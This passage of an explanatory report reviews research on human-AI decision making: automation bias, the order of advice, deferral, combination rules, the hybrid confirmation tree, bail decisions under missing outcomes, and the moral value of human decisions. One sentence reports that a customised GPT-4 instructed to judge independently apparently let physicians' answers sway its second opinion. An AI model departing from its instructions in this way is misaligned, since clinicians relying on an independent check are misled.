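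People's habits also change with the AI's reliability. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding is the best support for the worry behind the dominance trap, but it is compatible with *Leaving money on the table*. As a system improves, people may accept more of its advice and so miss more of its rare errors, yet still accept less than its accuracy warrants. The pathologists' results fit both findings. Their diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, although in 81 of these their unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong.

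The kind of error an AI makes matters as well as the number. von Felten and colleagues found that an AI trained on too many dengue cases disrupted people's ability to judge when to rely on it, whereas people who used a version trained on balanced data got better at this over time. Xu and colleagues tested 122 questions on which their model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's outputs led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and made no significant difference on those it got wrong.

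Expertise generally protects against bad advice. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong recommendations that came first in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists, so this is weak evidence on its own. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on a task of identifying military targets. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. But experts do not always make good use of correct advice, as the radiologists who read the knee scans showed.

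Explanations have no consistent effect. In Pesapane's study, both kinds of bias fell by about half with heatmaps, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the last round, after reading the same cases twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The heatmaps may also have exposed the manipulation if they still reflected the AI's original reasoning and not the altered category, whereas a genuine mistake would come with a heatmap that matched it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), visual explanations did not remove the harm that a systematically biased AI did to clinicians' diagnoses. Among the expert dermatologists in Berger's data, advice with explanations was no better than advice without them.

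Many researchers recommend that people judge the case before they see the AI's answer. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. But it made little difference in Pesapane's own experiment, where radiologists erred in 65 of 180 cases when they saw the bad advice before judging and in 61 of 180 when they saw it afterward. Schoeffer and colleagues warned that judging first may also encourage the opposite mistake by anchoring people to their own answer.

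## Does the order and method of combining judgements matter?

Dominance in accuracy depends partly on how people and AI work together. The same people using the same software might score below the AI alone if they see its answer after judging a case, but above it if they see the answer before. A hospital could also hide the AI's answer from the doctor, use the software to select which cases a doctor decides, or combine their separate judgements by a rule.

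All these procedures replace some of the AI's answers, so a procedure beats the AI alone only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. In the hundred cases, the person judged first and then saw the AI's advice. This procedure corrected 7 of the AI's errors but introduced 12 new ones.

### Advice before or after the first judgement

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders in two experiments. In the first, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half the scans, the AI's answer appeared alongside the images. For the other half, the radiologists had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. Half the scans in each group also came with a map of the regions most relevant to the AI's answer. In the second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 heart recordings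 (ECGs) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two orders.

The knee-scan figures in the table average the more and less specialised radiologists in proportion to their numbers.

| | Knee scans, no map | Knee scans, with map | ECG, novices | ECG, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80% | 80% | 45% | 66% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
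| Judgement first, then advice | 85% | 78% | 63% | 68% |
| Advice with the case | 84% | 85% | 83% | 82% |

In both experiments, people did better when they saw the advice first. With ECGs, the order determined whether the AI was dominant, because people who judged first scored below the AI while those who saw the advice first scored well above it. With knee scans, the order made almost no difference unless the radiologists also saw a map.

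Two of the four failures in Campagner and colleagues' "dominance trap" appear to come from these same experiments. The scores for those failures, 77% for knee scans and 66% for ECGs, are from people who judged each case before seeing the AI's advice. In both experiments, people who saw the advice with the case outperformed the AI, so the order may explain part of the trap.

Cabitza and colleagues had not expected this result, because early advice might have biased people towards the AI's mistakes. One of their explanations is that people who have committed to an answer tend to defend it, which fits the evidence that people often refuse good advice. But the ECG result is surprisingly large. The AI was right on 70% of the recordings, so even someone who accepted all its right answers would need to be right on 43% of the others to score 83%. Novices were right only 45% of the time unaided, so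 they would have had to accept nearly all the right advice and almost never be misled by the wrong advice. Nobody measured how well the advice-first group did without AI, so a difference in ability between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

The randomised trial of physicians using a customised GPT-4, described earlier, found a smaller difference. The first version of the trial report, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), put the advantage of seeing the AI's opinion first at 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and at 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. Judging from the transcripts, the physicians' answers also seem to have influenced the AI's second opinion, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. If so, asking the physician first made the AI's advice less independent.

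Letting the AI go first can also bring its errors into the final judgement. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either a radiologist or a commercial AI read each mammogram first, and a second radiologist then confirmed or changed the result. The odds that the second radiologist overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, probably because the AI gave more false alarms. It correctly cleared 79.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers.

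### Passing some cases to a person

Under deferral, the software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts this with methods in which a person decides every case and the software chooses what help, if any, to offer. Online platforms often use deferral to moderate content, according to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Software removes obviously prohibited posts, and people decide the ambiguous ones.

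Suppose the software in the hundred cases knew when it was wrong. If it withheld its advice in those 20 cases, the person would avoid three mistakes and the score would rise from 75 to 78. If it instead deferred to the person in those cases and decided the other 80 itself, the score would be 90, because the person would get 10 of the 20 right. Deferring scores higher because the person can no longer reject the software's right answers.

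Real software has to estimate when to defer. The best rule for minimising errors is to pass on a case when

Pr(person is right) > Pr(AI's most likely answer is right)

where both probabilities depend on what the software can observe about the case. Low confidence in the AI's answer is not enough. If the software passed on its 25 least certain cases, and the AI would have got 15 of them right and the person 14, the score would fall from 80 to 79.

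Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the part of the system that assigns cases must be accurate enough to identify where the person is better and where the AI is. This gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and they argue that it becomes impossible when the person relies on information unavailable to the software. For example, an algorithm with no data on the professor's broken leg has no basis for passing the case to the doctor who knows about it. This may limit how far organisations can rely on the tentative finding that experiments dividing the work between people and AI had better results.

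Even perfect deferral can waste information, because it uses only one party's answer in each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a task that has four possible answers and two relevant facts, one known to the machine and the other to the person. Suppose each combination of facts points to a different answer, and all four answers are equally common. Each party can rule out two answers and guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. If they guess independently, at least one is right 75% of the time, so deferral can do no better than that, while someone who knew both facts would always be right.

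### Combining two answers by a rule

A rule can use both the person's and the AI's answers in every case. Nalisnick and colleagues examine one such method, which Kerrigan and colleagues proposed. It starts with the AI's probability for each answer and adjusts that probability using the person's past record.

In the second section's version of the hundred cases, the person correctly identifies 30 of the 40 ill patients and wrongly calls 20 of the 60 healthy ones ill. Suppose the AI gives a new patient a 40% chance of being ill and the person says the patient is ill. The combined probability is

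(0.40 × 30/40) / (0.40 × 30/40 + 0.60 × 20/60) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

The rule therefore selects the person's answer. With this record, it does so whenever the AI's probability is between about 31% and 73%, and selects the AI's answer outside that range. Nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI, so automation bias and self-anchoring cannot affect the final decision.

However, the calculation assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's probabilities. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this assumption fails as the AI's predictions approach the best possible with the information it has, so the combined probabilities become less reliable. The rule also uses only the person's answer, not how confident they were in it.

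### A second person for disagreements

A simpler procedure needs no past records. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) named this procedure the hybrid confirmation tree in their paper *The hybrid confirmation tree*. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, call it displacement, because the AI no longer advises anyone directly.

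Cabitza and colleagues compared it with other procedures in four medical studies, which seem to include the knee-scan and ECG experiments from 2023.

| | Knee MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Judgement first, then advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
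| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement scored highest in three studies and beat the AI alone in each. On ECGs, it did worse than the AI, and showing the advice with the case was best. The knee-scan comparison may overstate displacement's advantage, because the 77% for judging first is close to the 2023 result with maps and well below the 85% without them.

The researchers simulated the displaced procedure by repeatedly drawing a case and one or two recorded judgements at random; no hospital or experiment ran it. They calculated its margin of error from the number of draws, which they could set as high as they liked, so the margins do not show how much the results would vary with other doctors or cases. They also offer formulas for predicting which procedure will be most accurate. Their formula for advice shown with the case never gives a score below the AI's, but physicians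 with AI scored below the AI alone in most of the trials described earlier.

The results for displacement are easier to explain. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. Rearranging the formula shows that the procedure beats the AI alone only if

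a / (1 − a) < (h / (1 − h))²

The procedure can beat the AI only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of the person's odds. For people who are right 76% of the time, as on the knee scans, it can beat any AI that is less than about 91% accurate. For people who are right 54% of the time, as on the ECGs, the limit is about 58%, so it can't beat the ECG AI, which is 70% accurate.

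If errors were independent, which is a strong assumption, people who are right 70% of the time could beat an AI that is up to about 84.5% accurate. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six data sets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, world events and criminal rearrest. It was more accurate than a majority vote of three people on every data set, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than people.

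This is because people tend to make the same mistakes. In five of the six data sets, people's answers resembled other people's more than they resembled the AI's. When the first person wrongly disagreed with the AI, the second was therefore more likely to make the same mistake than if their errors had been independent. The knee-scan study may have avoided some of this problem because its AI was simulated, so the AI's errors did not necessarily fall on the scans that people find hard. The radiologists and the AI agreed 68% of the time, close to the 66% expected if their errors were independent.

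### Does the tree beat advice, and does it beat the AI?

In their other 2026 paper, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in the ten data sets described in the previous section. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), although the interval for the gain included zero in four data sets.

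The researchers also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or other extra information. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, on which unaided people did barely better than chance. A second person who is almost guessing cannot reliably settle a disagreement. The AI was much more accurate, so people would have done better to accept more of its advice.

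The tree's advantage comes from people accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person gave the AI's answer 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people receiving advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person gave the right answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements.

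Some of the gain may come from the extra person, whose judgement the tree used in 20% to 49% of cases. A fairer test would also let people with AI advice consult a colleague. As in the displacement study, the researchers calculated the tree's results from existing judgements. A second person in a real hospital might realise that every case they receive is disputed and judge it differently as a result.

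The tree was about as accurate as the AI alone. For every hundred cases, it corrected about six of the AI's wrong answers and changed about six right answers to wrong ones. It narrowed the gap where people with advice had scored below the AI and increased their lead where they had scored above it.

In the hundred cases, the first person and the AI agree on 70 and are right in 60 of those. They disagree on the other 30, of which the first person gets only 10 right. The tree's score is 60 plus the number of disagreements that the second person gets right. The second person must get more than 15 right for the tree to beat the person with advice, and more than 20 for it to beat the AI alone.

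| Procedure | AI answers corrected | AI answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Judgement first, then advice | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| Tree, second person always answers like the first | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Tree, second person has the accuracy found in the ten data sets | 5 | 6 | 79 |
| Tree, second person is right in 70% of disagreements of either kind | 7 | 6 | 81 |
| Deferral of exactly the cases the AI gets wrong | 10 | 0 | 90 |

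A second person with the same overall accuracy as the first can do much better on these 30 cases if the two make different mistakes. If the second person is right in 70% of the disagreements, the tree beats the AI by one case, which ends the AI's dominance. At the accuracy Berger and colleagues found, the AI stays ahead. The person with advice got five fewer answers right than the AI, and the tree recovers four of them.

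The tree's advantage over ordinary advice may depend on how accurate the second person is. In five of the data sets, when the second person was in the most accurate third of participants, the tree beat ordinary advice by 17 points for the least accurate first judges and 5.6 points for the most accurate. The tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the second person was in the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgement and keep its best specialists for disagreements.

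As with advice, the standard rises as the AI improves. If the AI were right in 27 of the 30 disagreements, the second person would have to be right in at least 28 to beat it. A better procedure could reduce the number of right answers lost to human error, but it would end the AI's dominance only if the people using it could recognise the AI's few remaining mistakes without rejecting as many of its right answers.

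## Is accuracy on the test set the right yardstick?

Every score so far has depended on knowing the right answer to each case, but in bail decisions many of those answers are missing. A judge wants to know whether an arrestee would miss court or commit a crime if released, but courts can observe this only for arrestees who are released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions they are evaluating also determine which outcomes they can see. Burgess's study of paroled offenders had the same problem.

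Leaving out cases with unknown outcomes would not make the comparison fair. The judge's unnecessary detentions would never count as mistakes, because nobody finds out that a detained person would have behaved well. The comparison would also exclude an algorithm's mistakes when it recommended releasing dangerous people whom the judge detained.

### How a trial can get around missing outcomes

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) works out what a randomised trial can establish despite these gaps. It applies the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond at the first hearing after an arrest. People on a signature bond can go free without paying, while people on cash bail have to deposit money with the court. The judge's choice does not completely settle who goes free, because some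 people pay their bail and others stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, wants them held.

The advice in this trial came from the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed scoring formula much closer to Burgess's count than to a language model. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond.

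Chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case. The researchers then defined a correct decision by what the arrestee would do if released on a signature bond. This is a potential outcome, meaning what would happen under a particular decision even if nobody makes it. Cash bail is correct for someone who would get into trouble on a signature bond, and a signature bond is correct for someone who would not. A miss is giving a signature bond to someone who gets into trouble, and a false alarm is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have.

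The method rests on several assumptions. The two groups of cases must be alike apart from the recommendation, and every case must have had some chance of being in either group. Random assignment ensures both. The recommendation must also affect arrestees only through the judge's decision. This would not hold if the judge told arrestees their scores and that changed their behaviour. Finally, a recommendation in one case must not influence the judge's decision in another. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge who had learned how the formula scores people could still have applied that knowledge to cases without a recommendation, which would make decisions in the two groups look more alike than they should.

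An invented example shows how the comparison works.

| Per 100 arrestees | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no trouble | 60 | 62 |
| Signature bond, trouble (misses) | 15 | 13 |
| Cash bail, outcome on a signature bond unknown | 25 | 25 |

Nobody knows how many of the 25 people on cash bail would have behaved well. But random assignment means that, apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If that number is S, the judge makes S − 60 false alarms alone and S − 62 with the recommendation. The recommendation therefore prevents two false alarms, whatever S is. In general,

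change in errors = change in misses − change in correct signature bonds

In the example, this is −2 − 2 = −4, so the judge makes four fewer errors with the recommendation, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown. If a false alarm does ℓ times as much harm as a miss, the last term must be multiplied by ℓ.

The formula never decided a case by itself, but the researchers could calculate what it would have recommended for everyone. Only its disagreements with the judge affect the comparison. Suppose the formula would have imposed cash bail on 20 of the 75 people to whom the judge, deciding alone, gave a signature bond, and 5 of those 20 got into trouble. The formula would have been right about 5 people and the judge about 15, so the formula would have made 10 more errors than the judge.

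Suppose the formula would also have given a signature bond to 9 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. If all 9 would have got into trouble, the formula makes 9 more errors than the judge on these cases, and if none would have, it makes 9 fewer. Added to the 10 extra errors already counted, this means the formula makes between 1 and 19 more errors overall, so the judge does better even though the exact gap is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues can narrow such bounds using outcomes for similar people in the other group. They can also calculate bounds for an algorithm that played no part in the trial.

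### What happened in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and present the results as an illustration of their method. The judge agreed with the formula in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it. The recommendations therefore had some influence, but they did not significantly change the judge's accuracy on any of the three risks or clearly make the judge better at choosing when to overrule the formula.

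The formula was harsher than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see its recommendation, following it would have meant cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond, and a signature bond for 89 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Used alone, the formula would have produced significantly more unnecessary cash bail for all three risks, without a clear reduction in misses. Its total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's only for violent crime. The paper's introduction also claims this for missed court dates, but the detailed results do not support it.

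The counts help explain the difference. By the reasoning in the example, the formula does worse than the judge even in its best case if fewer than 53 of those 195 people (27%) got into trouble. Only 5% of all arrestees committed a new violent crime, but 18% missed a court date and 25% committed any new crime. The last two rates were probably higher among the people the formula classified as risky.

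The result also depends on the relative harm of the two errors. For missed court dates, the judge was significantly better than the formula if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge was better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. The formula was not significantly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Comparing the formula with the judge who had seen its recommendations gave similar results, so the trial provides no evidence that the formula dominates the judge in accuracy.

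This does not show that the risk scores are worse than the judge's own assessments. The second formula, which turns scores into recommendations, also accounts for how much risk the county will tolerate, and a more lenient cut-off might have avoided many of the false alarms. The researchers also asked Meta's Llama 3 to decide from the same facts about each arrestee. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge, but they tried only one set of instructions, and the model is now several generations old.

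The definition of a correct decision is also flawed because it ignores whether cash bail would prevent a crime. If someone would commit a crime under either cash bail or a signature bond, imposing cash bail counts as correct even though it prevents nothing. Some of the same researchers earlier proposed a method that separates preventable crimes from those that would happen anyway, but it requires stronger assumptions.

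### Comparing people with a rational agent

Even when every outcome is known, the gap between two accuracy scores does not show how well a person could have done with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* proposes comparing people with a rational agent that sees the case, the person's initial judgement and the AI's advice, and knows how all three relate to the correct answer. The agent chooses either the person's judgement or the AI's advice, whichever is more likely to be right.

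The measure uses four scores, shown here for the hundred cases.

| Score | How to reach it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the AI or always follow the person, whichever is better | 80 |
| Benchmark | A rational agent chooses between them in each case | 90 |
| Benchmark at the person's reliance level | A rational agent has to follow the AI in exactly 11 of the 30 disagreements | 81 |
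| Actual performance | The person makes the final decisions | 75 |

The third score is what a rational agent would get if it followed the AI in only 11 disagreements, as the person did. It would use all 11 to accept right advice and would reject all 10 pieces of wrong advice, but it would also have to reject the other 9 pieces of right advice. Its score would be 60 + 11 + 10 = 81.

The person's shortfall then divides into two parts, each measured against the 10 right answers that the benchmark adds to the baseline:

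reliance loss = (90 − 81) / (90 − 80) = 0.9

discrimination loss = (81 − 75) / (90 − 80) = 0.6

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline.

A second person could also get 75 answers right, but for a different reason. This person follows the AI in 19 disagreements, 12 times rightly and 7 times wrongly. A rational agent following the AI 19 times would score 89, so the second person's reliance loss is only 0.1 and the discrimination loss is 1.4. Both people are five answers behind the AI, but the first would gain a lot by accepting more of the AI's advice, while the second mainly needs to get better at telling good advice from bad.

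The benchmark of 90 is high because it assumes that the available information always reveals who is right. Suppose instead that a radiologist's only clue to who is right is whether the image is blurred. The person is right in 8 of the 12 disagreements about blurred images, and the AI is right in 16 of the 18 about clear ones. The best strategy is to trust the person on blurred images and the AI on clear ones, which gives 60 + 8 + 16 = 84 correct answers. The person in the hundred cases would then be 9 answers below the benchmark instead of 15, because anyone could get the other 6 right only by luck.

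The measure changed the interpretation of some earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that people with an AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on law school admission questions. The new analysis confirmed this but showed that the teams had achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Participants followed the AI more often than a rational agent would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which suggests that explanations should help people recognise the cases an AI gets wrong.

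In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, even a rational agent could do only slightly better than the AI alone. Synergy was therefore almost impossible whatever the participants did, so its absence is weak evidence about their judgement.

These analyses used the generous benchmark, which counts some unavoidable errors as the participants' failures. The researchers report that a more cautious version, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions. Both versions limit the final decision to one of the two original answers, so they do not cover new answers that emerge from a conversation with an AI.

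### Synergy as evidence of reliability

All of these measures treat better decisions on past cases as the goal. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán object to making synergy the goal. They consider a patient deciding whether to believe a diagnosis from a doctor who used AI. In their view, the patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis if the process behind it is reliable, that is, if it usually gives adequate answers in cases of that kind. Past synergy is one kind of evidence of reliability, along with sound scientific methods, proper training, and a hospital that monitors errors and checks the software after updates.

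Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always accepts a perfect AI's answers is part of a reliable process, but has no synergy with the AI because nobody can outperform it. If a doctor is right 30% of the time, an AI 35% and the two together 40%, they have synergy but are still too inaccurate for patients to rely on. An average gain can also hide worse results for one group of patients.

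Synergy can also cost more than it is worth. Ferrario and colleagues therefore subtract the cost of working together:

net gain = reduction in errors compared with the better member − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement that an organisation requires for each unit of cost. Suppose a person scored 83 in the hundred cases, making three fewer errors than the AI, but took five extra hours. A hospital that required at least half an error avoided per hour would have a net gain of 3 − (0.5 × 5) = 0.5, while one that required a full error avoided per hour would have a net loss of 2. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of software. The examiner and the software usually agree, and each extra check takes time and needs documentation that a court will accept, so a slight improvement may not justify the delay.

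Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, apply similar reasoning to choosing software. Experts need time to deal with advice that contradicts them. An AI with lower overall accuracy may therefore be a better adviser if it is strong where a particular expert is weak and stays silent when its advice is unlikely to be worth the time. Choosing an AI by its test score can miss the better adviser.

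These are good reasons not to make synergy the only target, but they do not make accuracy less important. Ferrario and colleagues treat accuracy as the main part of an adequate prediction. If the AI alone and the doctor with AI are both reliable, the hospital would still have to compare their errors and costs to settle who should decide, and that comparison depends partly on how it values an expert's time. The philosophers also do not give fixed weights to the different signs of reliability, so two hospitals could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

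### The worth of a human decision

Accuracy may not be the only reason to involve a person. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software classifies a growth in the lung as benign. The radiologist notices the growth's irregular edges, knows that the patient has smoked heavily and concludes that the growth is probably not benign, but trusts the software anyway and sends the patient home.

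Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, because the radiologist has considered the contrary evidence. In the weak form, the person never checks it. They regard the weak form as negligence. They also object to the strong form because the radiologist acts against their own judgement, which undermines their autonomy, and fails in a duty to the patient, who is owed a justification based on the facts of the case. The software is usually right, which is a reason to trust it but does not account for the irregular edges. They even consider an error of this kind morally worse than the same error by a system with explicit authority to decide, because the human was there to exercise judgement.

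The law gives some support to human involvement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as an example of a rule that limits solely automated decisions. A person who faces jail or the loss of a benefit may reasonably want a human to consider their case and answer for the result, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

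A person can sign off on a decision that a machine has in effect made. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A Polish system sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The report treats a decision as automated in effect if the person accepts the output mainly because it came from a machine. Dominance in influence therefore matters morally, apart from accuracy. Someone who copied every answer from a more accurate AI would make fewer errors than they would alone, but the people affected would no longer be getting a human decision.

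Keeping a person involved can also shift blame onto them unfairly. The EDPS warns organisations against making operators scapegoats for failures caused by poor design or training. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for supervising a system only if they can change the result, know enough about the situation and control their own actions. Someone who can't tell the system's good advice from its bad advice may not meet the second condition, so discrimination loss matters for responsibility as well as accuracy.

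The moral argument has limits, some of which Jovchevski and colleagues accept. They allow that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people at tasks they cannot check, and that human intervention may then be undesirable. Their account also relies on accuracy more than it appears to. In the experiment on tumour cells described earlier, experts switched 67 assessments to the AI's side of the threshold, making 38 wrong and correcting 29. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as strong automation bias, although the experts gave up their own judgement in all 67. If giving up one's judgement wrongs the patient, it should do so in the 29 as well, so if only the 38 are objectionable, the wrong lies at least partly in the errors.

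A human decision does not automatically protect people's rights. The EDPS cites a study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI, which was designed to reduce bias for some participants but not for others. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS says oversight is meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. It also recommends ways for people to challenge decisions, including in court, which would make it possible to hold someone accountable for a system without having them decide every case.

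Requiring a human decision lowers accuracy much more in some settings than in others. In Dane County it apparently did not lower accuracy at all, because the formula did not outperform the judge. In the kidney-disease trial, GPT-5 alone was more accurate than the clinicians who used it. Anyone who wanted the clinicians to have the final say in such cases would have to justify about 20 more missed diagnoses per hundred.
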